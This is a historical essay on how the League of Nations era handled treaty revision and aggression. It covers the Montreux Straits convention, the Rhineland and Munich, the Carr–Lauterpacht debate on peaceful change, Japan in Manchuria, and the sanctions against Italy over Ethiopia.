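The Straits convention signed at Lausanne in 1923 barred Turkey from keeping forces along the Dardanelles and the Bosporus. In exchange, Britain, France, Italy and Japan promised to help protect the area. By 1936 Japan had left the League and Italy was at war in Ethiopia, so the promise was worth little. On 10 April Turkey told the other parties in a note that circumstances had changed and proposed negotiations.

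The conference opened at Montreux on 22 June. The convention signed on 20 July allowed Turkey to fortify the Straits and gave it the work of the international commission that had supervised them. States outside the Black Sea accepted limits on the size of the fleets they could send there and on how long the ships could stay. Italy, under League sanctions, did not attend but accepted the convention in 1938.

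Russia had announced its release from the Black Sea clauses in 1870 and bargained afterwards, whereas Turkey asked first. Turkey also had a strong position because Britain wanted its friendship in the Mediterranean, the Soviet Union wanted a safer Black Sea, and everyone knew that Turkey could send troops into the zone without permission.

Germany revised the peace settlement unilaterally on 7 March 1936 by sending troops into the Rhineland. The Treaty of Versailles had barred German forces from the area, and Germany had freely promised at Locarno to leave it demilitarised. Germany claimed that a new treaty between France and the Soviet Union had already broken the Locarno agreement. The League Council found Germany in breach on 19 March, but Britain and France did not try to remove the troops. France and Belgium lost a buffer, and France's allies further east lost some of their protection,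 because France could no longer march easily into western Germany to help them.

The Munich Agreement came closest to what Mussolini had proposed in 1933. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia where about three million German speakers lived, and threatened war. On 29 September 1938 the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy met in Munich and agreed that German troops would begin occupying the region two days later. Czechoslovak representatives waited in a hotel during the meeting. Their government gave in because Britain and France would not support it if it refused. The agreement provided for votes in some disputed districts, but these never took place.

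The League Assembly was in session in Geneva that month, and nobody asked it for advice under Article 19. On 30 September, the day Czechoslovakia accepted the terms, the League opened amendments to the Covenant for signature. According to the Office of the Historian, the amendments would have removed wording that tied the Covenant to the peace treaties, including the reference in Article 4 to the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers".

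The table compares the attempts.

| Case | Who asked | How | Who decided | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of 1904, 1920–21 | Bolivia | Request under Article 19 | Jurists found it out of order | Bolivia, which stayed without a coast |
| Treaty of Sèvres, 1920–23 | Turkey | War, then a conference | Turkey and the Allies | Greece, Armenians, Kurds and the people exchanged |
| Unequal treaties, 1929 | China | Motion on the use of Article 19 | The Assembly, by a compromise text | China, while the privileges lasted |
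| Reparations, 1931–32 | Germany | Plea that it could not pay | Germany and its creditors | The creditors, later the United States |
| Four-Power Pact, 1933 | Italy | Proposal to three other powers | The four powers | Nobody, since it never took effect |
| Straits convention, 1936 | Turkey | Note to the other parties | The parties, except Italy | Outside naval powers, which accepted limits |
| Rhineland, 1936 | Nobody | Military occupation | Germany | France, Belgium and France's eastern allies |
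| Sudetenland, 1938 | Germany | Threat of war | Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Czechoslovakia |

### The debate on peaceful change

By the mid-1930s lawyers and historians were discussing these problems under the name "peaceful change". The best-known argument for concessions came from E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). Carr thought a treaty mostly reflects the balance of power when the parties sign it, and stays the same when that balance later shifts. States that benefit from the treaty then defend it as law, while the others see it as serving only their rivals' interests. Within a country, a legislature can change outdated laws before people rebel against them. No such body existed between states, and Carr did not expect governments to create one.

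E. H. Carr took bargaining between employers and trade unions as his model for peaceful treaty revision. Employers often make concessions because they fear a strike, and both sides can come to accept the result as reasonable. Carr argued that satisfied powers should likewise give ground to rising ones before a war forces them to, guided as far as possible by a shared idea of what is fair. In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he described Munich as the nearest recent approach to settling a major question by peaceful change, but he removed that passage from the 1946 edition.

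Hersch Lauterpacht had already answered this kind of argument in lectures published in 1937. He held that peaceful change, properly understood, required states to accept a legal duty to obey changes made by a competent international body. Without that duty, revision depended on who could make the most convincing threat. The record of Article 19 supports him, since Bolivia and China, which had serious complaints but could not threaten anyone, got almost nothing. But his remedy required governments to give up the veto that had made Article 19 useless, and they showed no sign of doing so.

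Carr's comparison with industrial bargaining also fits Munich badly. An employer who raises wages takes part in the negotiation and pays the higher wages himself. At Munich, Britain and France made the concession without Czechoslovakia at the table, and Czechoslovakia lost territory and its border fortifications. Britain and France promised to guarantee what remained of the country, but when Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain declared that the guarantee had lapsed.

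It is harder to judge whether earlier concessions would have prevented the war. Carr's supporters could say that the victors refused Germany's moderate governments what they later allowed Hitler to take. That is partly true, although the Allies left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and had in effect cancelled reparations before Hitler took office. Hitler's aims also went well beyond revising the treaty, as the occupation of Prague showed. A fairer settlement in the 1920s might therefore have weakened his support at home without satisfying him once he was in power.

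Montreux is better evidence that states could revise a treaty peacefully. Most of the governments whose rights were at stake took part and could have refused, but several wanted something from Turkey. Like Turkey, Bolivia had asked before acting, but it had nothing that Chile wanted as much as the coast.

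## Japan in Manchuria and its withdrawal from the League

Japan had treaty rights in Manchuria, the north-eastern provinces of China, long before its army occupied the region. After defeating Russia in 1905, it took over Russia's lease of a peninsula there and the railway leading north from it, and kept troops to guard the line. According to *After the Enquiry*, Manchuria had 28 million Chinese inhabitants, 230,000 Japanese and 800,000 Koreans, who were Japanese subjects. Between September 1931 and March 1933, Japan seized the whole region while holding a permanent seat on the League Council. It left the League after the Assembly rejected its claims.

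### The explosion at Mukden

The fighting began near the city of Mukden on the night of 18 September 1931, after Japanese officers staged an attack on the railway as a pretext (EBSCO, *Japan Withdraws from the League of Nations*). The League of Nations (1933) printed both sides' accounts in the notes to the Assembly's report. The Japanese army said that a patrol of seven men and a lieutenant heard an explosion on the railway at about 10.30 p.m., chased some fleeing Chinese soldiers and came under fire from several hundred more. A company of 120 men then occupied part of the Chinese barracks. China said that Japanese troops opened fire without provocation and shelled the barracks and the arsenal.

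The civilian government in Tokyo had not ordered the operation, but it defended the army abroad and did not call it back. China appealed to the Council under Article 11 on 21 September and asked for a commission of inquiry the next day. Japan refused and proposed direct talks. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, also opposed sending a commission without Japan's consent, because he hoped Japan's moderate foreign minister could restrain the army if foreigners did not humiliate him. The Council settled for Japan's promise to withdraw, which had no deadline.

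In October, Japan used its own vote to block a firmer resolution. Two days later, the Irish delegate, Lester, told Dublin that the League's prestige would be "tremendously enhanced" if Japan left Manchuria without anyone invoking Article 15. If other delegates shared this hope, they had a reason to keep using a procedure that let Japan obstruct them.

### An inquiry on Japan's terms

On 21 November Japan itself proposed a commission of inquiry. Its delegate insisted that the commission must not intervene in negotiations between China and Japan or supervise troop movements, according to *Mutual Denials*, a press report from Paris in Papers Past. Lester writes that China's delegate, Alfred Sze, at first said he could not support a commission unless the fighting stopped and Japanese troops returned to the railway zone. China accepted the commission on 10 December without obtaining either condition.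 Japan also reserved a right to act against bandits in Manchuria, which gave its army a reason to keep advancing.

The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria* complained that the Council had removed every word that might make Japan uncomfortable, and had taken two and a half months to grant what China had requested in September. Japan gained time and a chance to have outsiders examine its complaints about China, but it could not control what the commission would find.

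Lord Lytton, a former governor of Bengal, chaired the commission. The other four members came from France, Germany, Italy and the United States, so none came from a small state. The commission left Europe in early February 1932, travelled by way of New York and Japan, and reached Manchuria on 21 April. The table compares the League's progress with that of the Japanese army and government.

| League's step | Japan's action around the same time |
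|---|---|
| 30 September 1931: the Council records Japan's promise to withdraw | 8 October: aircraft bomb Chinchow, in southern Manchuria |
| 10 December 1931: the Council creates the commission | Early January 1932: troops occupy Chinchow |
| 19 February 1932: the Council refers the dispute to the Assembly | 5 February: troops occupy Harbin, in the north |
| 11 March 1932: the Assembly rules out recognising conquests | 9 March: local authorities under Japanese control form the state of Manchukuo |
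| 2 October 1932: the League publishes the Lytton report | 15 September: Japan recognises Manchukuo |
| 9 December 1932: the Assembly orders a new attempt at conciliation | Early January 1933: troops take Shanhaikwan, at the Great Wall |
| 24 February 1933: the Assembly adopts its own report | Early March: troops complete the conquest of Jehol province |

### Shanghai and the move to Article 15

China changed its legal approach when the conflict spread to Shanghai. *The League from Year to Year*, the League of Nations' yearbook, reports that Japan's consul-general had presented five demands, two of which required the city to control the anti-Japanese movement, which was boycotting Japanese goods, and to dissolve its organisations. On the afternoon of 28 January 1932, he announced that the Chinese mayor had accepted all five and that the reply was entirely satisfactory. Japanese marines entered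 a Chinese district that night anyway, and the resulting battle lasted until early March. China estimated its losses at 24,000 soldiers and civilians killed, wounded or missing.

On 29 January China invoked Articles 10 and 15 of the Covenant. Japan objected, but the Council's president answered that the Council could not judge whether the request was justified, because a request from any member obliged the League to investigate. In February the twelve Council members outside the dispute appealed to Japan to respect China's territory. Japan replied that it had acted in self-defence and could not regard China as an organised country within the meaning of the Covenant.

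China then had the dispute transferred to the Assembly, where many more small states could speak. On 11 March the Assembly declared that members must not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by means contrary to the Covenant or the Pact of Paris. Stimson had announced a similar American policy in January. Japan said it agreed with the principles but did not vote, because it denied that Article 15 covered the whole conflict. According to a press report from Tokyo later that month, Japan had definitely decided to leave the League as soon as it could, because the League planned to apply Article 15 if direct talks with China failed. Japan did not give notice for another year.

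On 31 May, Japan finished withdrawing the divisions it had sent to Shanghai. Britain, France, Italy and the United States had their own interests in the city and helped negotiate the armistice. Japan had also said that it wanted no territory there, so withdrawing meant giving up much less than leaving Manchuria would have.

The Assembly's report was due within six months, by 19 August, but the commission had not finished its work, so the Assembly extended the deadline with the consent of both parties. Japan used the interval to recognise Manchukuo, eleven days after the commissioners signed their report and before the League published it.

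### What Lytton's commission found

The commission concluded that the Japanese operations on the night of 18 September "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence". It acknowledged that the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves. It also found that no "genuine and spontaneous independence movement" had created Manchukuo, where Japanese officials and advisers held the main power.

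The commissioners also accepted parts of Japan's case. They acknowledged Japan's large investments in Manchuria and agreed that Chinese officials had not fully protected the rights of other inhabitants. They treated the boycott as part of the dispute, and did not think that restoring the conditions of early September 1931 would bring lasting peace. They proposed wide self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with protection for Japanese interests. This would have given Japan much of what it had claimed to want, but would have required it to give up the state it had just recognised.

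In the Assembly's debate that December, Czechoslovakia, the Irish Free State, Spain and Sweden pressed for a clear condemnation. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, instead stressed the commission's criticisms of China, which pleased the Japanese delegation. A committee of nineteen members then tried to negotiate a settlement. Japan refused to let it invite the United States and the Soviet Union, both outside the League, to take part.

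On 9 February 1933 the committee asked Japan whether it accepted self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty. Japan answered five days later that recognising Manchukuo's independence was the only guarantee of peace in the Far East. Conciliation had failed, so the committee finished the report that Article 15 required.

The Assembly adopted the report on 24 February, with only Japan voting against it. The report found that both sides bore some responsibility for the earlier tension, but that China bore none for what followed 18 September. According to Papers Past's *Japan in Manchuria*, the report added that even a state acting in legitimate self-defence had to submit its dispute to peaceful settlement under Article 12. After the vote, Matsuoka Yōsuke, the chief Japanese delegate, led his delegation out of the hall.

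### Leaving under Article 1(3)

Japan gave notice of its withdrawal from the League on 27 March 1933. Its foreign minister, Count Uchida, said that most League members gave more importance to "upholding inapplicable formulae than to assuring peace", as the Evening Post's *Reasons Stated* (1933) reported. In *Japan and the League* (1933), The Spectator answered that Japan was claiming the right to interpret the Covenant for itself and to judge its own case.

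Article 1(3) required a departing member to give two years' notice and to fulfil all its international obligations, including those under the Covenant, by the end of that time. It remained a member with all its duties until then, so a government could not escape the Covenant by announcing its departure just before an attack.

The article did not specify who would decide whether a departing member had met its obligations. On a strict reading, Japan could not leave in March 1935, because it still controlled Manchuria in defiance of the Assembly's findings. But that reading would have kept the worst offenders in the League permanently. The League did not contest the withdrawal. Gilbert, the American consul at Geneva, telegraphed Washington that the Secretary-General had called the separation "an accomplished fact" and had said that Japan no longer had any right or obligation towards the League.

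Japan nevertheless kept the Pacific islands north of the equator that it had taken from Germany in the First World War and governed under a League mandate. According to Papers Past, a Japanese representative argued in February 1933 that the Allies had assigned the islands before the peace treaty existed, and said that anyone who wanted them would have to bring gunboats. The argument had some basis, since the Allied leaders had chosen the mandatory powers. But the Covenant said these powers governed on the League's behalf, which was hard to reconcile with Japan's departure. No government tried to remove Japan from the islands, and it continued to send the League annual reports on them for several years.

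Japan immediately stopped attending the Council and Assembly but stayed in the League's other bodies. These dealt with subjects such as health, transport and the drug trade, and by the late 1930s they used more than half of the League's budget (Tsagourias, 2020, *The League of Nations and Visions of World Order*). This let Japan keep the cooperation it found useful without answering for its actions in Manchuria.

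When Japan left the League, it lost its place in the League's political debates and its Council seat, with the veto that had protected it under Article 11. These losses mattered more after Japan began a full-scale war against China in 1937. In September 1938 the Council invited Japan to accept a member's obligations for that dispute. Japan refused, and the Council declared that each member could apply sanctions individually. No member imposed a general trade embargo, but Japan ended its remaining cooperation with the League by a notice of 2 November, which Cultural Japan's catalogue lists among the Tokyo war crimes trial exhibits.

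### Why no sanctions followed

Article 16 required sanctions only against a member that had "resorted to war" in breach of the Covenant. In 1933 the Assembly stopped short of finding that Japan had done so, partly by stating that the case was not one of a country declaring war without first trying conciliation. China and Japan had not declared war or broken off diplomatic relations, and China did not formally invoke Article 16 at the time.

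The invasion of Jehol was harder to excuse. As a League member, Japan had promised not to go to war with a state that accepted the Assembly's recommendations, and China had accepted them. Article 12 also barred war for three months after the report, but Japanese troops finished conquering Jehol within two weeks. Japan claimed that the province belonged to Manchukuo. League members could have rejected that claim and treated the campaign as war, but most did not want the duties that would have followed.

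The Depression made those duties especially unwelcome. Britain had abandoned the gold standard on the day China first appealed to the League, and governments with mass unemployment were reluctant to cut off more trade. In November 1931, a member of the House of Commons asked whether anyone had recently breached the treaty that kept China open to foreign trade. Simon answered, "Not, I think, in this connection," according to Hansard.

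An embargo also needed the participation of the United States, which bought roughly two-fifths of Japan's exports. President Hoover supported non-recognition but opposed economic sanctions. After the Assembly's vote, the American government broadly endorsed the League's findings and sent a non-voting representative to its advisory committee on the dispute. The Soviet Union declined to join the committee. It had a long border with Manchuria, wanted to avoid war, and had offered Japan a non-aggression pact in December 1931.

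If Japan had answered sanctions by attacking ships or colonies, Britain would have had to provide much of the naval force to respond. Britain's main fleet was in Europe, and its base at Singapore was unfinished. In early 1932, the British chiefs of staff warned that British possessions in Asia were vulnerable to attack.

Many officials also sympathised with Japan at first, because it had genuine railway rights in Manchuria, China was divided by civil war, and Britain and France had treaty privileges in China themselves. This sympathy explains the delays of 1931 better than the inaction of 1933. By then, the commission had rejected Japan's main justification and no other government had voted with Japan in the Assembly, but the League was no closer to imposing sanctions. Governments therefore seem to have been deterred more by the burden and danger of enforcement than by doubts about the case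 against Japan.

Britain stopped arms exports to both China and Japan in late February 1933. Other suppliers did not follow, and Britain lifted the ban about two weeks later. An equal embargo would have hurt China more, because Japan had a large arms industry.

In 1936 the American lawyer Charles Fenwick blamed the League's failures on the great powers' conflicting interests, which its members' "corporate unity" was too weak to overcome. White's *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security* questions whether the League's design made it incapable of providing security. In the Manchurian case, the League investigated and reached a judgment over Japan's objection, which supports White on procedure. Its failure to enforce that judgment supports Fenwick, although two of the powers whose help mattered most were outside the League.

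### Whether condemnation was worse than silence

Critics of the Assembly's decision could argue that it drove Japan out of the League without freeing any part of Manchuria. Continued mediation might have kept Japanese delegates in Geneva and preserved some influence over the moderates in Tokyo. Condemning Japan without penalties also showed other governments that they risked little by ignoring a condemnation.

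Those who favoured condemning Japan expected public judgment to have some effect by itself. In February 1932 The Spectator wrote that a declaration was useless in itself, but that the weight of world opinion behind it should impress Japan. A year later the London *News-Chronicle*, as quoted in Papers Past, welcomed Japan's departure, arguing that nothing would weaken the League more than a nominal member openly defying the Covenant.

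The historian A. J. P. Taylor later argued that people had exaggerated the importance of the Manchurian affair. He thought the League had done what Britain believed it was for, by limiting the conflict and ending it, if unsatisfactorily. China and Japan signed a truce in May 1933, but the Japanese army dictated the terms, and fighting on a much larger scale began four years later.

Condemning Japan was probably the better choice. Japan had recognised Manchukuo five months before the vote and rejected even self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, so a milder report would probably not have persuaded it to withdraw its troops. Silence would have made it easier for governments to treat the conquest as lawful. Instead, very few recognised Manchukuo, and China kept its legal claim. This did little for the people living under occupation. In *The League Crushing Verdict*, Time asked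 in 1933 whether Japanese troops would still hold Manchuria in twelve years. They held it until the Soviet army defeated them in August 1945.

The League members' more serious fault was promising in Article 10 to preserve one another's territory, which gave China reason to expect more than a judgment. They also took seventeen months to reach that judgment, while Japan's position became harder to reverse.

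### Germany leaves over arms equality

Germany gave notice that it would leave the League less than seven months after Japan did. It complained that the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed it while its neighbours kept large forces. It had stopped taking part in the League's disarmament conference in July 1932 but agreed to return that December, when the other leading powers there accepted the principle of equal rights.

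Hitler came to power the next month, before the powers had agreed how to apply that principle. On 14 October 1933 Simon presented a plan that would keep Germany waiting under international supervision for about four years before the heavily armed states began to disarm. Germany left the conference the same day and announced that it would leave the League too. It had some grounds to complain that the plan postponed the equality it had been promised, but it was already rearming in secret and did not want inspections.

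Japan had left after the League judged its conduct, while Germany left during a negotiation, before facing any such judgment. Leaving did not release Germany from the arms limits, which were in a different part of the Treaty of Versailles. But Germany no longer sat on the Council, where other governments could question it about those limits, and no government penalised it for leaving. Britain, France and Italy were the only permanent members still attending the Council until the Soviet Union joined in September 1934.

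## Italy's war on Ethiopia and the limits of sanctions against a permanent member

In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, another member of the League. The Council's members found within days that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty governments then cut off part of their trade with it. Italy conquered Ethiopia anyway, and the sanctions ended in July 1936. League members never used the economic sanctions of Article 16 against any other state.

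### From Wal-Wal to the invasion

Wal-Wal was a group of wells in dry country near the border between Ethiopia and Italian Somaliland. In November 1934 a British and Ethiopian boundary commission arrived with a large Ethiopian escort and found Italy's colonial troops holding the wells. The commission withdrew but its escort stayed, and the two forces fought on 5 December. According to a League report in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), Ethiopia placed the wells about 100 kilometres inside its own territory and asked for arbitration under a 1928 treaty. Italy said there was nothing to arbitrate and demanded an apology, a salute to its flag, punishment of the offenders and compensation, much as it had demanded of Greece before occupying Corfu in 1923.

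Ethiopia appealed to the Council under Article 11 in January 1935, just after France and Italy had reached an understanding in talks in which Ethiopia had no part. Pierre Laval, the French foreign minister, signed agreements with Mussolini in Rome on 7 January. France ceded small pieces of African territory, and in a secret letter it gave up its economic interests in Ethiopia except those connected with its railway there. In return, Laval wanted Italian help against Germany. Mussolini later claimed that Laval had also promised him a free hand politically in Ethiopia, which Laval denied.

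The Council spent the next eight months on the skirmish at Wal-Wal. In March Ethiopia asked it to act under Article 15, which would have taken away Italy's vote. Italy objected that the 1928 treaty came first, and the Council waited. *The League from Year to Year (1935)* (League of Nations, 1936) records that the arbitrators stopped work in July because Italy would not let Ethiopia argue that it owned the wells. The Council accepted Italy's view that ownership was outside the task of the arbitrators, who unanimously found on 3 September that neither government was responsible for the fighting.

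Meanwhile, Italy was sending troops to East Africa. Its delegate, Baron Pompeo Aloisi, later told the Council that this was no secret, since the troops had to pass checks at the Suez Canal.

Britain, France and Italy also discussed Ethiopia in Paris in August, without an Ethiopian delegate. Britain and France proposed a plan of foreign assistance that would take account of Italy's special interests, and they did not rule out territorial changes. Italy rejected the plan.

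On 4 September, the day after the arbitrators' award, Italy gave the Council a long list of complaints about slavery, border raids and disorder in Ethiopia. It said its dignity would suffer if it continued to debate with Ethiopia "on a footing of equality". Slavery did exist in Ethiopia, but Italy had not brought any of these complaints to the League before. A committee of five Council members proposed that foreign advisers help to reorganise Ethiopia's police, finances and other services under League supervision. Ethiopia accepted this as a basis for talks, but Italy rejected it. The Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, had pulled his troops back 30 kilometres from the frontier to avoid incidents. When he announced that he would have to mobilise, Italy called this a threat and invaded on 3 October.

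### The finding of 7 October

The Council moved quickly after the invasion, partly because it had finally begun an Article 15 report in late September. When it voted on the report on 7 October, Ethiopia and the thirteen members outside the dispute were in favour, and Italy was against. The president, Enrique Ruiz Guiñazú of Argentina, declared the report adopted unanimously, because the parties' votes did not count.

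A separate committee of six had considered whether Italy had broken the Covenant. Italy had ignored the waiting period in Article 12 by attacking before the Council reported on the dispute. The committee did not have to decide whether Italy's complaints were justified, because even a member with good grounds for complaint had to follow the procedure.

Aloisi had received the committee's conclusions only that morning and asked for one more day to consult his government. Ruiz Guiñazú refused, but said Italy could put its case at another meeting. He then asked the members for their views one by one. Fourteen, including Ethiopia, agreed that Italy had begun a war in disregard of Article 12. Ruiz Guiñazú recorded this as the judgment of fourteen states rather than as a formal Council decision, which Italy might have claimed a right to block.

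By 10 October, fifty of the fifty-four states present in the Assembly had taken the same position. Italy disagreed, as did Austria and Hungary, and Albania opposed sanctions. The three states that supported Italy all had close ties to it. The Assembly's members judged Italy one week after the invasion, whereas the Assembly had taken seventeen months to reach a judgment on Manchuria.

### Sanctions by separate national decisions

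Read literally, Article 16 required every member to break off all trade, financial and personal contact with Italy at once, but members chose to do much less. In 1921 the Assembly had recommended starting with economic pressure to avoid a wider war, although the related amendments to the Covenant never came into force. In 1935 members tacitly set aside military action and kept their diplomatic relations with Italy.

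League members organised the sanctions through a Co-ordination Committee, in effect a conference of governments. The committee could only make proposals, and each government decided whether to put them into its own law. This kept Italy from using a Council vote to obstruct the sanctions, but no one could compel a reluctant government to take part. The table uses figures from the League of Nations yearbook.

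| Proposal | What governments agreed to do | Governments accepting |
|---|---|---|
| I | Stop arms exports to Italy and lift any arms embargo on Ethiopia | 52 |
| II | Stop loans and credits to Italy | 52 |
| III | Stop imports from Italy, except gold, silver and most printed matter | 50 |
| IV | Stop exports to Italy of transport animals, rubber, and various metals and ores | 51 |
| V | Help one another to make up for lost trade | 49 |

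The first four proposals took effect on 18 November 1935. Albania, Austria, Hungary and Paraguay did not take part, and Switzerland did not apply the import ban. Among states outside the League, Egypt joined the sanctions and Brazil declined. The United States banned arms exports to both sides. Germany promised only to keep its citizens from making exceptional profits out of the war.

The committee chose materials for Proposal IV that came mainly from League members. Most of the world's rubber, for example, came from British Malaya, Ceylon and the Dutch East Indies. This made the embargo harder to evade but left odd gaps. Members could not sell Italy iron ore or scrap iron but could still sell it steel. On 6 November a smaller directing body, the Committee of Eighteen, proposed extending the embargo to oil, coal, iron and steel, but only once conditions would make this effective. Governments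 never put the extension into force.

### What sanctions did to Italy's trade and gold

Italy imported heavily before the sanctions began, so its trade in November 1935 was well above normal. *Economic Sanctions*, a press report based on League figures, puts its trade at 79 per cent of normal in December and 55 per cent by February 1936. Exports to Italy from the states applying sanctions fell by 44 per cent on average, according to *Effects of Sanctions*, a report from April 1936. British exports to Italy fell from about 1.84 million gold dollars in February 1935 to 82,100 in the latest month reported, so Britain bore far more of the burden than most members.

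The import ban was supposed to deprive Italy of the foreign currency it needed for purchases abroad. Italy could still pay in gold, and its reserves fell quickly. The Economist's *Italy. Dwindling gold reserves* (1936) gives these figures for the Bank of Italy's gold:

- 5,811.5 million lire at the end of 1934
- 4,251.4 million at the end of September 1935
- 3,027.3 million at the end of December 1935

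Sanctions were only one cause of Italy's gold losses. The Bank of Italy had already lost more than a quarter of its gold before the invasion, and preparing for and fighting the war were both expensive. But the bank lost another 29 per cent in the last three months of 1935. In July 1936 the Press Association's *End of Sanctions* reported an estimate that Italy had lost half of its gold reserve. Italy devalued the lira that October.

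These were serious losses, and Italy could not have sustained them for many years. But its army needed only seven months.

### Oil and the Suez Canal

An oil embargo might have worked faster, since the Italian army depended on lorries and aircraft. In February 1936 experts from twelve governments estimated that Italy had used about 3.5 million tons of oil in 1935 and had enough in stock for two and a half to three months. They concluded that a universal embargo would take full effect in three to three and a half months.

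League members could not impose a universal oil embargo by themselves, because the United States, one of the two largest exporters, was not a member. It had supplied only 6.6 per cent of Italy's oil between 1931 and 1934, but it had enough oil to replace all of Italy's other suppliers. The experts thought an embargo would still work if the United States kept its sales to Italy at their earlier level. Otherwise, they expected it only to make Italy's oil more expensive and harder to get. The American government had asked companies not to increase their sales, but it could not make them comply, and sales rose sharply.

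By the time the experts reported, an oil embargo would probably have been too late, because it would have taken full effect in late May and Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May. If members had imposed one with the other sanctions in November, and Italy's stocks had been similar, it would have taken full effect around the beginning of March. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later wrote that Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The experts' figures show that this was an exaggeration, but Mussolini had clearly taken the threat seriously.

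Coal was a less promising target for sanctions. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a study in economic history, compares Italian industry's coal consumption with domestic production, imports from Germany and the state railways' stocks. It concludes that Italy could have withstood a coal embargo from November 1935 to June 1936.

Closing the Suez Canal would have put more direct pressure on Italy, which supplied its army through it. Britain had troops in Egypt, but closure would have raised a legal problem because an 1888 convention kept the canal open to all ships in war and peace. Some supporters of the League argued that the Covenant took precedence, but governments were mainly worried that Italy would fight. History's *Ethiopia stands alone as Italy invades* says that members left oil out of the sanctions and kept the canal open because they feared war in Europe, and it calls the sanctions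 "deliberately ineffectual". That is too harsh, since the sanctions halved Italy's trade, but members did avoid the steps most likely to stop the invasion quickly.

### The Hoare-Laval plan

As sanctions began, Britain and France looked for terms Mussolini would accept. On 2 November the Belgian prime minister, Paul van Zeeland, suggested in the Co-ordination Committee that the two governments seek a settlement. Its members approved, although the committee had no authority to give the two governments this task. The British foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, met Laval, now also prime minister, in Paris on 7 and 8 December, and they agreed on a plan.

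Ethiopia would cede eastern Tigre, in the north, and land along its borders with the Italian colonies. In the south it would set aside a large zone, still formally Ethiopian, where Italy would have exclusive economic rights, including ownership of unoccupied land. In exchange, Ethiopia would receive a port, preferably Assab in Italian Eritrea, with a strip of land leading to it.

The plan offered Italy more territory than its army had conquered by then. Two great powers had drafted it without Ethiopia while they were applying sanctions against Italy for the invasion. The Ethiopian delegate called it "a complete and flagrant negation" of the League's September proposals, which had respected his country's territory.

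French newspapers revealed the terms almost at once, and the British public was outraged. The cabinet, which had approved the plan, abandoned it, and Hoare resigned on 18 December. The next day the Council thanked both governments and declined to express an opinion on their suggestions.

The plan failed, but it gave Italy time. The Committee of Eighteen made no decision on oil in December, and the experts did not meet until February. *The League of Nations, 1935-6*, an official Irish review in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy, complained that the plan had checked the momentum of the previous autumn, and also blamed the practice of giving the work to small, "hand-picked" committees.

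On 2 March 1936 Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, said Britain would support an oil embargo if others did. France asked for another attempt at conciliation first. Five days later German troops entered the Rhineland, and France became even less willing to make an enemy of Italy, a guarantor of the Locarno treaty.

### The end of sanctions and Italy's withdrawal

Italy bombed towns and broke a treaty promise by using poison gas. Haile Selassie left Ethiopia at the beginning of May, and on 9 May Italy announced that it had annexed the country. Haile Selassie asked the Assembly for help in person on 30 June. The Spectator wrote that week that the declared views of Britain and France had made the end of sanctions inevitable. South Africa's delegate, Charles te Water, wanted to continue them whatever the consequences.

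On 4 July the Assembly approved a resolution that led to the end of sanctions, by 44 votes to one, with Ethiopia opposed and several abstentions. Two days later the Co-ordination Committee set 15 July as the date for ending sanctions. According to the Press Association, the committee's chairman, Augusto de Vasconcellos of Portugal, said sanctions had been incomplete because the League was not universal.

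Mussolini still had reason to resent the League, because it had not recognised the conquest. In September 1936 the Assembly allowed Ethiopia's delegates to keep their places, and Italy stayed away. Italy gave notice of withdrawal on 11 December 1937, a month after joining Germany and Japan in the Anti-Comintern Pact. Britain and France recognised Italian rule in Ethiopia in 1938, hoping to keep Mussolini from moving closer to Hitler. The finding of October 1935 therefore protected Ethiopia's legal claim less well than the Assembly's report had protected China's. Ethiopia recovered its independence in 1941, after British and Ethiopian forces defeated the Italians.

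### The Soviet expulsion

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on 30 November 1939. Finland appealed to the League three days later. The Soviet government refused to attend, claiming it was at peace with Finland because it had signed a treaty with a rival Finnish government it had just set up. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion, and the Council expelled the Soviet Union the same day.

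Belgium, Bolivia, Britain, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, France and South Africa voted for expulsion. Only Britain and France were permanent members. No Council member voted against.

Nobody had proposed expelling Italy in 1935, although the same rule would have allowed it. Governments hoped to negotiate with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. By December 1939 Britain and France were at war with Germany, and the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany that August. They had little to lose by expelling the Soviet Union. The expulsion did little for Finland. The Assembly asked members to send Finland aid, and some did, but the League did not organise sanctions. Finland had to cede about a tenth of its territory in March 1940.

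| Permanent member | Breach | Finding | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Seizes Manchuria, 1931–33 | Assembly report, February 1933 | None, though few states recognise Manchukuo | Gives notice in March 1933, leaves in March 1935 |
| Germany | Reintroduces conscription, March 1935 | Council resolution, April 1935 | None | Gives notice in October 1933, leaves in October 1935 |
| Italy | Invades Ethiopia, October 1935 | Fourteen states on the Council and fifty in the Assembly, October 1935 | Partial economic sanctions, November 1935 to July 1936 | Gives notice in December 1937, leaves in December 1939 |
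| Soviet Union | Invades Finland, November 1939 | Assembly resolution, December 1939 | Expulsion | Expelled in December 1939 |

### Bad rules, missing powers or unwilling ones

Tsagourias lists the usual explanations for the League's failure, including a defective design, a lack of enforcement powers, and members that did not honour their commitments. Others blame the absence of important states.

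The Council's design does not explain the outcome very well. The unanimity rule did not protect Japan or Italy from an adverse judgment, because Article 15 excluded their votes. Governments also found a way to impose sanctions on Italy without asking the Council for a decision that Italy could veto. The rules did help Italy gain time in 1935, when it used the 1928 treaty to argue for delaying action under Article 15, but the Council chose to accept that argument. Ethiopia had asked the Council to act under Article 15 in March, but Britain and France preferred to keep Italy in a procedure that Italy could control.

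Article 16 was a more serious weakness. It required a complete break with an aggressor, which few governments were prepared to make, and it let each government decide how far to comply. A smaller but firm obligation might have produced an oil embargo in November, but members would still have had to decide who would respond if Italy attacked the British fleet.

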